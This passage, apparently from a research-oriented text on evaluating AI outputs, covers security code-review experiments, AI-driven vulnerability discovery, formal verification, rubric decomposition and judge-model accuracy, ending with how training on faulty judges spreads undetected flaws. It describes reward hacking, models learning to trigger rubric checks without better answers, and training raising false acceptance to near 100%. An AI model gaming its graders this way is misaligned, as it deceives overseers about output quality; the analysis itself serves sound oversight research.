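| The request and 7 tailored questions | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Simply stating the criterion raised the share of reviewers who found the log leak from 3% to 46%, and the share who found the MD5 flaw from 21% to 61%. This is good evidence that a written criterion can help a judge by directing attention. One participant who had received no security instructions said they had been looking at the code's structure and readability. Reviewers may often work like this by default. In the project behind Google's Chrome browser, only about 1% of reviewers' comments address security.

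Yet more than half of the reviewers who were looking for security problems still missed the log leak, in a program of 160 lines.

The checklists made no statistically significant difference beyond the request itself. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. This comparison involved 117 people, and the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 143. In their regression, the 95% confidence interval for the tailored checklist's effect on the odds of finding the MD5 flaw runs from less than half the odds to about four times the odds.

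In their explanations, one reviewer reported not noticing which algorithm the program used until the checklist prompted another look, and then remembering that MD5 was weak. Another searched Google to find out how strong it was. A third reviewer, who also had a checklist, didn't know that MD5 was weak and judged that it "was a good choice". Nothing suggests that this reviewer misunderstood what a secure algorithm is. The checklist drew attention to the choice of algorithm, but judging that choice required knowing about MD5's weakness.

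### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Missing facts don't explain every failure. A year earlier, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people code for managing employees' holidays. In every version, the underlying fault was that the program didn't check what users typed in.

One version of the program was open to SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The other let an employee buy a negative number of extra days off and receive money instead of paying it. Of the 80 reviewers given the first version, 52 found the flaw, compared with only 14 of the 66 given the second.

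The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a security flaw and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 reviewers who had missed the textbook flaw found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. That left 60 people who had not found the flaw in their code, 45 of whom had the version with the negative number. Some had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the security flaw.

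It takes no security training to see that paying for −5 days off would be a problem. Reviewers were probably looking for familiar patterns more than working out what each possible input would do. Several who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice. A reviewer who works this way will do worst on new kinds of flaw, and code from a system more capable than the reviewer could contain flaws unlike any they have seen.

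Both experiments used volunteers, who reviewed an unfamiliar program online in return for a $5 donation to charity. Professionals responsible for a product might take more care. They also review much larger programs, where the evidence for a flaw may be spread across many files.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose that 30% of programs have a serious flaw. A reviewer finds the flaw 46% of the time, as the reviewers looking for security problems did with the log leak, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 programs, 300 have a flaw. The reviewer catches 138 of these and passes the other 162, along with all 700 sound programs. About 19% of the 862 programs that pass therefore have a flaw.

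In general, if $p$ is the chance of a flaw before the review and $d$ is the chance that the reviewer finds it, then:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean review}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.54}{0.3 \times 0.54 + 0.7} \approx 0.19$$

The review has lowered the risk from 30% to 19%, which is useful but far from confirming that the code is safe. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently, two clean reviews leave a risk of about 11%. Getting the risk below 1% takes seven such reviewers. But if the second reviewer misses exactly the same flaws as the first, the risk stays at 19%, no matter how many such reviewers the supervisor adds.

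Real reviewers probably fall in between, because some flaws are harder for everyone. Suppose half of all serious flaws are as easy to recognise as the SQL injection, which 65% of reviewers found at first, and half are as unfamiliar as the negative number, which 21% found. Seven clean reviews would then leave a risk of about 4%, even if the reviewers never spoke to each other. Nearly all of that risk would come from the unfamiliar flaws.

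These calculations require knowing $d$, which supervisors can estimate only for flaws that somebody knew how to plant. For a new kind of flaw, $d$ could be close to zero, and a clean review would then be almost no evidence that the code is free of it.

### Flaws that survived years of review

Some software has had far more than seven reviewers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found flaws in several such programs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, by connecting to it. Anthropic also describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which a huge number of apps and websites use to play and convert video. The company says automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five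 million times without catching the flaw.

The maintainers of the two projects have confirmed parts of this account. In *OpenBSD Errata*, the OpenBSD developer bluhm (2026) announced a fix for two releases of the system in March, before Anthropic published anything. OpenBSD (2026) confirms in the patch that certain invalid network packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. The patch doesn't include the flaw's age or who found it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending working patches. The figure of five million, the details of the search and the flaws' ages are Anthropic's own claims, though outsiders can investigate the ages because both projects publish their code.

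Neither flaw was catastrophic. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, Plura points out that the developers fixed the OpenBSD flaw with three lines of code and classed the patch as a "reliability fix". He thinks nobody is likely to have used the flaw in a real attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), say that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and that attackers would probably struggle to turn it into a working attack.

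The flaws are still good evidence about review. If Anthropic is right about their ages, everyone who examined the relevant OpenBSD code between the late 1990s and 2026 and found nothing wrong falsely accepted it. The automated tests of FFmpeg show how repeated checks can share a weakness. The testing tools, called fuzzers, run a program on millions of randomly generated files to see whether it crashes. The faulty line fails only on a very unusual kind of file that random generation would hardly ever produce, so running the line another five million times on similar files would have added little evidence that it was safe.

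A correct verdict that code has no security flaw can become wrong when the code changes. Carlini and colleagues trace the mistake behind a flaw in FFmpeg to code from 2003, but say that it became a security flaw only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. A reviewer who checked the code in 2009 and found no flaw of this kind would have been right.

### Confirming a flaw and confirming there are none

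Anthropic's search worked because each flaw comes with an example that triggers it. Carlini and colleagues report that they gave the model a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. When it found something, it wrote a report that included a triggering example. A separate copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and important, and human experts validated the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

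Most of these flaws involve a program reading or writing computer memory that it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer can detect this while the program runs, so a person doesn't need to follow the model's reasoning to confirm the fault. When an earlier Anthropic model reported 112 bugs of this sort to the makers of the Firefox browser, all 112 were real. Outsiders can confirm such findings too. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE* (2026) records that the security firm Ada Logics judged a report of another FFmpeg flaw a "true positive", and that the maintainers acknowledged it and released a patch.

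A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Likewise, a supervisor cannot tell after the thousandth run whether any flaws remain, because the next run might find another.

For example, in June 2026, after Anthropic had searched FFmpeg for flaws, the security company JFrog reported another serious one. SecurityWeek's *FFmpeg PixelSmash Flaw Allows RCE on Video Players, Media Servers, NAS Appliances* gives it a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Anthropic may also have found it without announcing it, since it keeps most of its findings private until the maintainers have fixed them. Either way, it would have been wrong to conclude from the patches announced in April that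 FFmpeg had no serious flaws left.

A better searcher raises $d$, which makes a clean result stronger evidence that the code has no serious flaws. If a model finds 90% of serious flaws instead of 46%, a clean result lowers a 30% risk to about 4%. To work out the 90%, though, a supervisor needs to estimate how many flaws the model missed as well as count the ones it found.

### What a proof about software can establish

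Formal verification takes a different approach. Instead of searching for flaws, programmers prove mathematically that a program always does what a specification requires. A typical specification has this form:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ that satisfies } P, \text{ the program's result } y \text{ satisfies } Q$$

Suppose the rule for the holiday program is that an employee never pays a negative amount. The original program multiplies the number of days by the price per day. An attempt to prove the rule fails, and a verification tool can point out that −1 day breaks it. If the programmer adds a line that refuses negative numbers, the proof has two cases:

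1. The number of days is negative. The program refuses the request, so the employee pays nothing.
2. The number of days is zero or more. The price per day is positive, so the cost is zero or more.

Every whole number falls under one of the two cases, so the proof covers them all, including inputs that no tester would have tried.

It also relies on the computer doing arithmetic the way people do. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. Larger results wrap around and become negative. At 20 euros a day, 200 million days off should cost 4 billion euros, but such a program would record −294,967,296. A verification tool that assumes ordinary arithmetic would accept the repaired program, but one that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject it until someone set an upper limit on the number of days.

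The specification can be wrong too. If the programmer had required only that the cost equal the number of days multiplied by the price, the original program would have met that requirement, even for negative days. In the same way, a proof that a website never stores a password without first turning it into a code would succeed if the website used MD5. To write a specification that forbids MD5, someone has to know that it is weak, which the mistaken reviewer did not.

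### A verified kernel and its assumptions

In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein finished verifying a real piece of software in this way, a small operating system kernel called seL4. A kernel controls everything else on the machine, so a flaw in it is particularly dangerous. The team proved that about 8,700 lines of C always behave as the specification requires, and a computer checked the proof. No input can therefore make the verified code write outside its proper memory, the kind of fault that reviewers and fuzzers had missed in FFmpeg.

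The work took about 20 person-years, including developing new tools, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. People can trust the result without reading the proof, but someone should read the specification, which was about 4,900 lines long and not dramatically shorter than the code. Researchers later made this easier by proving that the specification guarantees some simpler rules, such as that a program can't change another program's data without permission.

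The team also listed the proof's assumptions: that the compiler translates the C code correctly, that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that some start-up code and low-level instructions outside the proof are correct. Klein and two colleagues later removed the need to trust the compiler on one type of processor by proving that the translated program matches the C code. Nobody can remove every such assumption, because at some point the proof has to describe a physical machine.

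Assumptions about hardware can fail unexpectedly. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that affected most computers then in use. Processors save time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed. The researchers showed that this work leaves traces, which a program can sometimes use to discover another program's secrets by measuring how long certain operations take. A proof about which memory a program may read was still valid, but it didn't cover timing, so it didn't keep the secrets safe on those processors.

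Many programmers settle for a weaker guarantee that takes much less work. They write in a memory-safe language, which rules out most memory faults automatically. These languages usually let programmers switch the protection off where they need direct control, and the guarantee then depends on the programmers being careful in those places. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory fault where the protection was off, in a program written in a memory-safe language. The program keeps cloud customers separate when they share a computer. Carlini and colleagues did not name it because its makers had not yet fixed the fault, so outsiders could not check the claim.

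A supervisor could ask an AI system to supply a proof with its code, just as one can ask for a Lean proof of a theorem. The judge would check a narrower criterion, "this program meets this specification, if these assumptions hold", and a computer would do most of the checking. If AI systems can write the proofs, the human work required could fall far below 20 person-years. For a kernel or a video decoder, experts can write down much of what security requires. For a site like Instagram, the specification would have to cover who may see each photo after its owner blocks a friend, leaves a group or closes the account. If the judge overlooked one of those cases, the proof could be correct and the site could still show private photos to strangers.

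## When splitting a criterion helps and when it only renames the difficulty

When a judge can't tell whether code is secure, its supervisor will often break the question into smaller ones, such as whether the program stores passwords safely and whether strangers can read its log. Replacing one criterion with several narrower ones that should add up to it is called decomposition, and every rubric depends on it. Decomposition can make a hard criterion much easier to apply, but it can also leave the hard part in place under a new name or drop it without anyone noticing.

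### Three conditions for a useful split

Splitting a criterion makes evaluation easier if three conditions hold:

1. The parts together imply the whole, so an output that meets every narrow criterion also meets the original one.
2. This judge can check each part with the time and tools available.
3. The judge's errors on the parts don't swamp the total.

DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks meet all three conditions. A plan satisfies the rules exactly when it satisfies each rule, a short program can check each one, and the program makes no mistakes no matter how many rules there are.

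A list of criteria can look complete even though meeting each one doesn't guarantee that the overall criterion is met. Suppose a judge decides whether a patient's medicines are safe by checking them one at a time. Warfarin alone may be safe for this patient, and so may several weeks of paracetamol alone. The judge could assess both correctly and still approve a dangerous combination.

Splitting a criterion also requires showing that the parts imply the whole, meaning that no output meets every part and still fails the original criterion. A theorem proves this for primality certificates, but for most rubrics people can only look for counterexamples. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A model writes bad answers that the current rubric might overlook, and a reviewing model that can't see the rubric points out their defects. If the rubric has no criterion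 for a defect, the system writes one. A single answer with an uncovered defect proves that the rubric has a gap, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the rubric is complete.

### Keeping the difficulty under a new name

Suppose a supervisor replaces "the code has no security flaws" with three criteria: no injection flaw, no memory flaw and no other flaw. Code that meets all three has no security flaws, but only because the third criterion includes every flaw the supervisor hasn't thought of. The MD5 passwords, the leaking log and the negative days off that reviewers missed in the two experiments would all count as "other".

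Suppose 100 programs each have one flaw, which is an injection flaw in 30, a memory flaw in 20 and something else in 50. A reviewer who looks for flaws in general finds half of each kind and passes the other 50 programs. With the three criteria and the same amount of time, the reviewer finds 45 of the 50 injection and memory flaws but has little time left for the rest and finds only 5, so 50 flawed programs still pass. This is relabelling, because the criteria look easier but require judgment that is as hard as before.

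The split may still be useful. If injection flaws do the most damage, catching more of them is an improvement. The supervisor also now knows where the remaining risk is. But passing all three checks is no better evidence of security than passing the original one.

Relabelling can also make a judgment look like a mechanical check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a training system from Huawei for questions about images. When a criterion has a known target, such as a time of day, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't shown the target, so it can't copy it.

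A more complex criterion might require the answer to correctly describe a man's red hat and his position to the left of a bicycle. Somebody could ask the model to output "true" or "false" and have a program check that the output is "true". The program would appear to verify the criterion, but the model would have done all the judging. The Huawei system forbids this. Its programs may only check values that the model has read from the answer, and criteria that need interpretation are explicitly assigned to a judge model.

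A program can be made to "check" any criterion if it only has to check a model's verdict. For example, it can confirm that a model answered "true" to "the proof is valid", but this adds nothing to the model's opinion of the proof. By contrast, Lean's kernel checks the proof itself.

### Answering an easier question

If the supervisor deletes "no other flaw" from the security list, the reviewer can check everything that remains. The reviewer now passes 55 of the 100 flawed programs: 5 with injection or memory flaws that the reviewer missed, and 50 with flaws that the list no longer covers. The supervisor has replaced the original question with an easier one, which does little harm if they report the result as "no injection or memory flaws found" but is dangerous if they report it as "secure".

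Good advice about rubrics can lead to substitution. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend leaving out subjective or complex criteria that "a simple verifier model cannot reliably grade", along with criteria that every model already passes. This is sensible because a criterion the judge can't apply adds noise to the score. But in the warfarin rubric, the painkiller criterion is the one a simple judge is most likely to get wrong. Without that criterion, the dangerous answer meets both remaining criteria and scores 1.0, the same score it would get if the judge had wrongly passed it on the painkiller criterion.

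Tkachenko and colleagues try to keep rubrics complete, and they test their system's rubrics against ones written by experts. Of the automatic methods they tried, theirs produced rankings of models' answers closest to those from the expert rubrics. However, the same judge model applied both sets of rubrics. If it can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, it may misjudge it with either rubric, and the two rankings will still agree.

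Judges can also substitute an easier question on their own. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, describe a simplified version of a real case. An AI assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The criterion required the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, so the response should have failed. The judge model passed it because the assistant had kept the key secret.

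### Criteria written as programs

Turning criteria into code removes the judge from each verdict, which would seem to prevent this sort of mistake. In *ExecRubrics*, a model reads each criterion once and writes a Python function that scores any answer. The fastest set of functions ran about 192 times as fast as a judge model reading the criteria in words.

The paper compares nine sets of such functions, written by three models with different software tools. On a collection of arguments that people had rated for quality, the best set picked the better argument 91% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.5 did without a rubric. On pairs of medical answers from HealthBench, the nine sets picked the better answer between 40% and 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 was right 64% of the time. The small judge model that used written criteria was right only 52% of the time, so the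 medical task was hard for it as well as for the functions.

A function can count words, search for phrases and measure sentence length. These features presumably correlate with quality more in arguments than in medical advice. Where they do correlate with quality, the easier question the program answers is a fair substitute for the original one, at least until a model trains on it. The paper warns that models could learn to trigger the checks without giving better answers.

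A program can also encode medical knowledge. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a function can deduct points from a response that suggests amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning. This check is useful because its author knew which drugs to list, but it will miss any drug that isn't on the list.

### How small errors add up

Even when the parts imply the whole and the judge is good at checking them, splitting a criterion gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge checks an argument step by step and wrongly flags 2% of the good steps. If these false alarms are independent, the chance that a sound argument of $n$ steps passes every check is

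$$0.98^{n}$$

A sound 20-step argument passes 67% of the time, and a sound 100-step argument only 13% of the time. Even with a false alarm rate that sounds low, the judge rejects most long arguments that are correct.

Bad arguments fail more often as well. Suppose the judge misses a bad step 30% of the time. An argument with exactly one bad step then passes with probability $0.3 \times 0.98^{n-1}$, which is 20% for 20 steps and 4% for 100. The ratio between the two acceptance rates is

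$$\frac{0.98^{n}}{0.3 \times 0.98^{n-1}} = \frac{0.98}{0.3} \approx 3.3$$

whatever the length. So when a 100-step argument passes, this is as good a sign as when a 20-step argument does. It just happens far less often, and a supervisor who insists on it will throw away most of the good work.

Having an expert recheck the flagged steps is a better remedy than relaxing the rule to allow two flagged steps out of 100. Under the relaxed rule, the judge accepts 68% of the sound arguments but also 49% of those with one bad step, so a pass is weak evidence that an argument is sound. A sound 100-step argument has two false alarms on average, and an expert who couldn't read all 100 steps might have time for two. Rechecking corrects only false alarms, because nobody looks again at the steps the judge has passed.

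Rubrics usually add up verdicts instead of requiring every one to be positive, and this makes them more tolerant of mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of equally weighted criteria that an answer really meets, $a$ the judge's false acceptance rate and $r$ its false rejection rate. The expected score is

$$a + (1 - a - r)\,s$$

Errors therefore shrink the score gap between good and bad answers. Suppose one answer meets 15 of 20 criteria and another meets 12. A judge with error rates of 10% gives the better answer the higher score about 90% of the time, counting a tie as half. With error rates of 44%, the figure is about 55%, barely better than chance. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that every criterion matters equally. But a judge can be right about 19 minor points and still be wrong about the important one, the painkiller.

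### How accurately judges apply single criteria

Researchers have recently begun to measure how often judge models are right about individual criteria. Most report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria it fails. A judge that guesses at random or passes everything would be expected to score 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for comparing judges because it doesn't depend on what share of the criteria are met. Ordinary accuracy does depend on that share, so a judge that passes everything can score well when most criteria are met.

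Peng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Tencent, collected 2,458 test items. Each has one criterion and either a research report written by a model or the full record of a model's work on a programming task. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% of them and settled the rest by checking again. These are the scores for five of the 18 judge models, with the average for human annotators:

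| Judge | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models are about as accurate as people on these items. The small Qwen model does nearly as well on reports, but much worse on programming records, which are about seven times as long. A judge may have to check dozens of actions scattered through a record to decide whether an agent used its tools properly. Judging several criteria at once also reduced accuracy far more on programming records than on reports. With four or five criteria per request, every model Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate on programming records, often by ten points or more.

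Some judges wrongly accept an answer that meets only part of a criterion, while others add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about programming records and too lenient about reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse. A supervisor therefore has to measure a judge's bias on the kind of work being judged before correcting for it.

Before testing, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, including some that combined several conditions. Their scores are therefore for criteria that had already been made as checkable as possible.

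Scores are much lower on the hardest items. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether a model had followed instructions. They kept only items on which four judge models initially disagreed. If all four agreed when they judged that criterion again on its own, the item went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments, and the items on which those two agreed became the hard set.

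The 12 judges tested on the hard set had balanced accuracies from 55.65% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 84.81% (o3). GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, scored 84.41% on the easy set and 55.97% on the hard one. At that level, a judge's error rates average 44%, as in the example where an answer's higher quality hardly ever helps it.

The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use than these numbers suggest, because Pan and colleagues selected items that models found difficult. The labels are also uncertain. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them, and the top scorer had helped to set the answers in the hard set. Even so, models can disagree over a criterion that any literate person would understand, since these criteria were about following instructions, not advanced science.

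The third study is closer to professional work. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, had AI agents carry out 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Two bankers judged the results against 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The team then tested Gandalf, a judge of its own design that can open the files and run calculations. It gave the wrong verdict on 9.2% of the criteria, but some kinds of check were much harder than others:

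| What the judge has to check | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| A figure matches the source data | 4.8% |
| The required sections and files are there | 4.9% |
| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% |
| The accounting follows the usual conventions | 10.9% |
| Values agree across sheets or files | 15.4% |
| The layout and style are right | 16.1% |

A typical rubric here had 104 criteria, so a 9.2% error rate means nine or ten wrong verdicts per piece of work. The two bankers disagreed with each other on 7.9% of the criteria.

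Access to the evidence appears to make a big difference. On a second set of tasks, which included managing a calendar, Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of the criteria. A rival system that saw only a snapshot of the agent's files was wrong on 21.8%, probably because a snapshot often can't show whether the agent sent a message or made a booking. Dücker and colleagues compared whole systems, though, so other differences between them may have contributed.

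Extra instructions helped less. Written guidance on banking conventions made Gandalf stricter: it caught slightly more real faults but also raised slightly more false alarms, so its overall score hardly changed.

### Whether several judges make the same mistakes

Errors on single criteria would matter less if different judges made different ones. Peng and colleagues found that their three leading models shared 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on programming records. If "shared" means that, of the items at least one of two judges missed, this percentage was missed by both, then independent errors at the models' error rates would give only about 4% and 7%. On that reading, the models tend to miss the same items, so combining them would help less than if their errors were independent.

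Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a much stronger effect. They compared ordinary judge models with two simpler models that output only a probability for each permitted verdict, with no reasoning. Despite the difference in design, when one of the simpler models, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. Many of the criteria required a grade on a scale, such as how good an essay's vocabulary was, and the human graders often disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be a difference in standards between models and people.

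Asking one judge several times has similar limits. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a majority vote among repeated verdicts helped, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Writing the answer into the criterion

A supervisor can sometimes make a criterion checkable by putting the missing knowledge into it. The judge who didn't know about paracetamol and warfarin can still apply "the answer does not recommend the full daily dose of paracetamol for more than a few days". The judge only has to read the answer, because the supervisor has already made the medical judgment.

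A reference answer does the same for a whole question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that without a reference answer, judge models agreed well with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A weak judge given an expert-written answer could outperform a stronger judge given a machine-written one. ProofGrader's marking schemes and the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues rely on the same transfer of knowledge.

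It probably also explains part of Gandalf's success. Many of the banking criteria include the expected result, for example that a value should be "within ±5% of $102.1bn". Dücker and colleagues suggest that written guidance made so little difference partly because the criteria already gave the judge what it needed. Such a criterion tests whether the judge can find and compare a number, which is far easier than valuing a company.

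The quality of the rubric then depends on what its author knows. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that when researchers replaced machine-written rubrics with human ones on the *RubricBench* test set, the accuracy of judge models rose by about 27% on average. Giving the models more computing time to write rubrics did not close the gap. Machine-written rubrics tended to focus on length and format and to miss requirements a person would take for granted.

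Nobody can write the reference for a superhuman output. A physician can put the fact about paracetamol into a criterion because physicians already know it. But if an AI system proposes a treatment that works through an undiscovered mechanism, no physician can specify what a correct account of it must contain.

A supervisor could ask a strong model for the reference instead. But if that model makes the same mistake as the system, the output will match the reference and the judge will pass it. Human references can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test, contain errors.

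A reference can also cause a judge to reject an output for being better than the reference. A physicist writing a model answer in 1904 on how light travels would probably have mentioned the aether. A judge who followed that answer would have marked down Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity.

Without a reference answer, the judge's ability has to keep pace with the system's. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured how often a judge without reference answers accepted wrong answers as the system producing them became stronger. The share rose from 32% to 83%, even though the criterion, the judge and the judge's instructions stayed the same.

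Some cases fall between these. A table of known drug interactions can help a judge catch bad advice that no expert has seen, as long as the table includes the reason the advice is wrong. Experts can supply facts that apply to many outputs even when they can't write the correct output. The judge can still make mistakes when an output depends on something outside the table.

### A test for telling the outcomes apart

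An experiment can show whether splitting a criterion has made the work easier more reliably than reading the list of criteria can. The supervisor collects good and bad outputs whose correct verdicts, both on the original criterion and on each part, have been established by someone trustworthy. The same judge, or randomly chosen groups of similar judges, then applies the original criterion to some outputs and the parts to others. Both conditions get the same total time and the same tools. Otherwise, an improvement might come only from spending longer on each output.

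The supervisor then compares how often the judge is wrong about the original criterion, and sorts the bad outputs that passed into two groups. In some, the output really failed one of the parts and the judge missed it. In others, the output met every part, so even a perfect judge would have passed it. For the 100 flawed programs, the results might look like this:

| Criteria the reviewer applied | Flawed programs passed | Reviewer missed a failed criterion | No criterion covered the flaw |
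|---|---|---|---|
| No security flaws | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No injection flaw, no memory flaw, no other flaw | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No injection flaw, no memory flaw | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| The three-part list, plus specific checks on passwords, logs and number fields | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The three-part list relabels the difficulty, since the total hasn't changed. The two-part list substitutes an easier question, because most of the failures are flaws it doesn't cover. Only the longest list makes the task easier, because it replaces much of "other" with specific things for the reviewer to look for. The supervisor also has to run the test on sound programs, in case the longest list leads the reviewer to reject too many of them.

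Few published comparisons meet all these requirements. The security checklist experiment came close, but it had too few reviewers to detect a moderate benefit. Barkallah and colleagues' method of splitting a proof into separate blocks is one of the better examples of real progress, because it raised fewer false alarms than the same number of runs with a plain prompt.

In other comparisons, judges did worse with rubrics. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o chose the better of two answers on a difficult benchmark 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with simple machine-written rubrics, which is worse than guessing. They also describe a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for comparing answers in pairs. The judges who compared pairs worked without a rubric,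 but they also saw a second answer. The study is therefore good evidence for comparing legal answers side by side, but weaker evidence that splitting the criterion caused the poor scores.

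## What happens when a model is trained on misapplied criteria

People usually measure a judge's error rate on a fixed set of outputs. But training makes whatever the judge passes more common, including outputs it passes by mistake, so the same judge can be wrong far more often at the end of training than at the start.

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are sound, and a judge passes every sound output and 20% of flawed ones. Out of 100 outputs, the judge passes the 90 sound ones and 2 of the 10 flawed ones, a pass rate of 92%. The other 8 have flaws the judge can detect, and training eliminates such outputs because they receive no reward. If the flaws the judge can't detect meanwhile spread to half of all outputs, the judge passes every output. The pass rate has then risen from 92% to 100%, while the share of sound outputs has fallen from 90% to 50%.

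The judge's false acceptance rate has gone from 20% to 100%, because the only flawed outputs left are ones it can't recognise. A supervisor who sees only the pass rate would think training had gone well.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment. A faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of training. After that, almost every answer earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving.

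### Why undetected flaws can spread

Removing detectable flaws is harmless in itself. If training did only that, 90 of the remaining 92 outputs, or nearly 98%, would be sound. Undetectable flaws become more common when outputs containing them are easier to produce than sound work or receive higher rewards.

On hard questions, wrong but convincing answers are often easier to produce than right ones. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard question, of which 1 is right, 3 are wrong but convincing and 12 are obviously wrong. The judge passes the right answer and the 3 convincing ones, so training makes all 4 more likely. If training keeps those 4 equally likely relative to each other and eliminates the rest, the model ends up right 25% of the time instead of 6%. The model has improved, but the judge now passes every answer, and three quarters of them are wrong.

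Flawed answers can also score higher than sound ones. If the warfarin rubric had another criterion, "names a specific painkiller", an answer that sent the patient to a pharmacist would fail it. An answer recommending weeks of full-dose paracetamol would meet it, and a judge who didn't know about paracetamol's interaction with warfarin would also mark that answer as safe. Training would then favour the dangerous answer over the cautious one.

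Mistakes about high-scoring outputs do the most damage. Many training methods reward the model but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the known ideal solution to that trade-off, which is

$$\text{new probability of } y \;\propto\; \text{old probability of } y \times e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that earns 1.0 has its old probability multiplied by about 22,000 before rescaling, and one that earns 0.65 by about 665. The judge who wrongly passes the painkiller therefore makes the dangerous answer about 33 times as likely, compared with other answers, as it should be. Raising a terrible answer from 0 to 0.35 is an error of the same size, but that answer's multiplier is still only 33, so the model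 will hardly ever give it. A judge's average accuracy treats these two mistakes as equally bad.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, has the most detailed measurements of this problem for rubrics. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four separate runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each pair, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other used a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B).

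A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria. The panel's verdicts were not used in training, so any difference between its score and the training judge's came from how they applied the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at answers to 300 test questions in each subject and found the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new passes, by weight, all three panel models rejected. For example, if the judge newly passed 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models rejected 13 of them, the share would be 65%. Counting only new passes shows what the model is currently learning from training.

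| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Share of new passes that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

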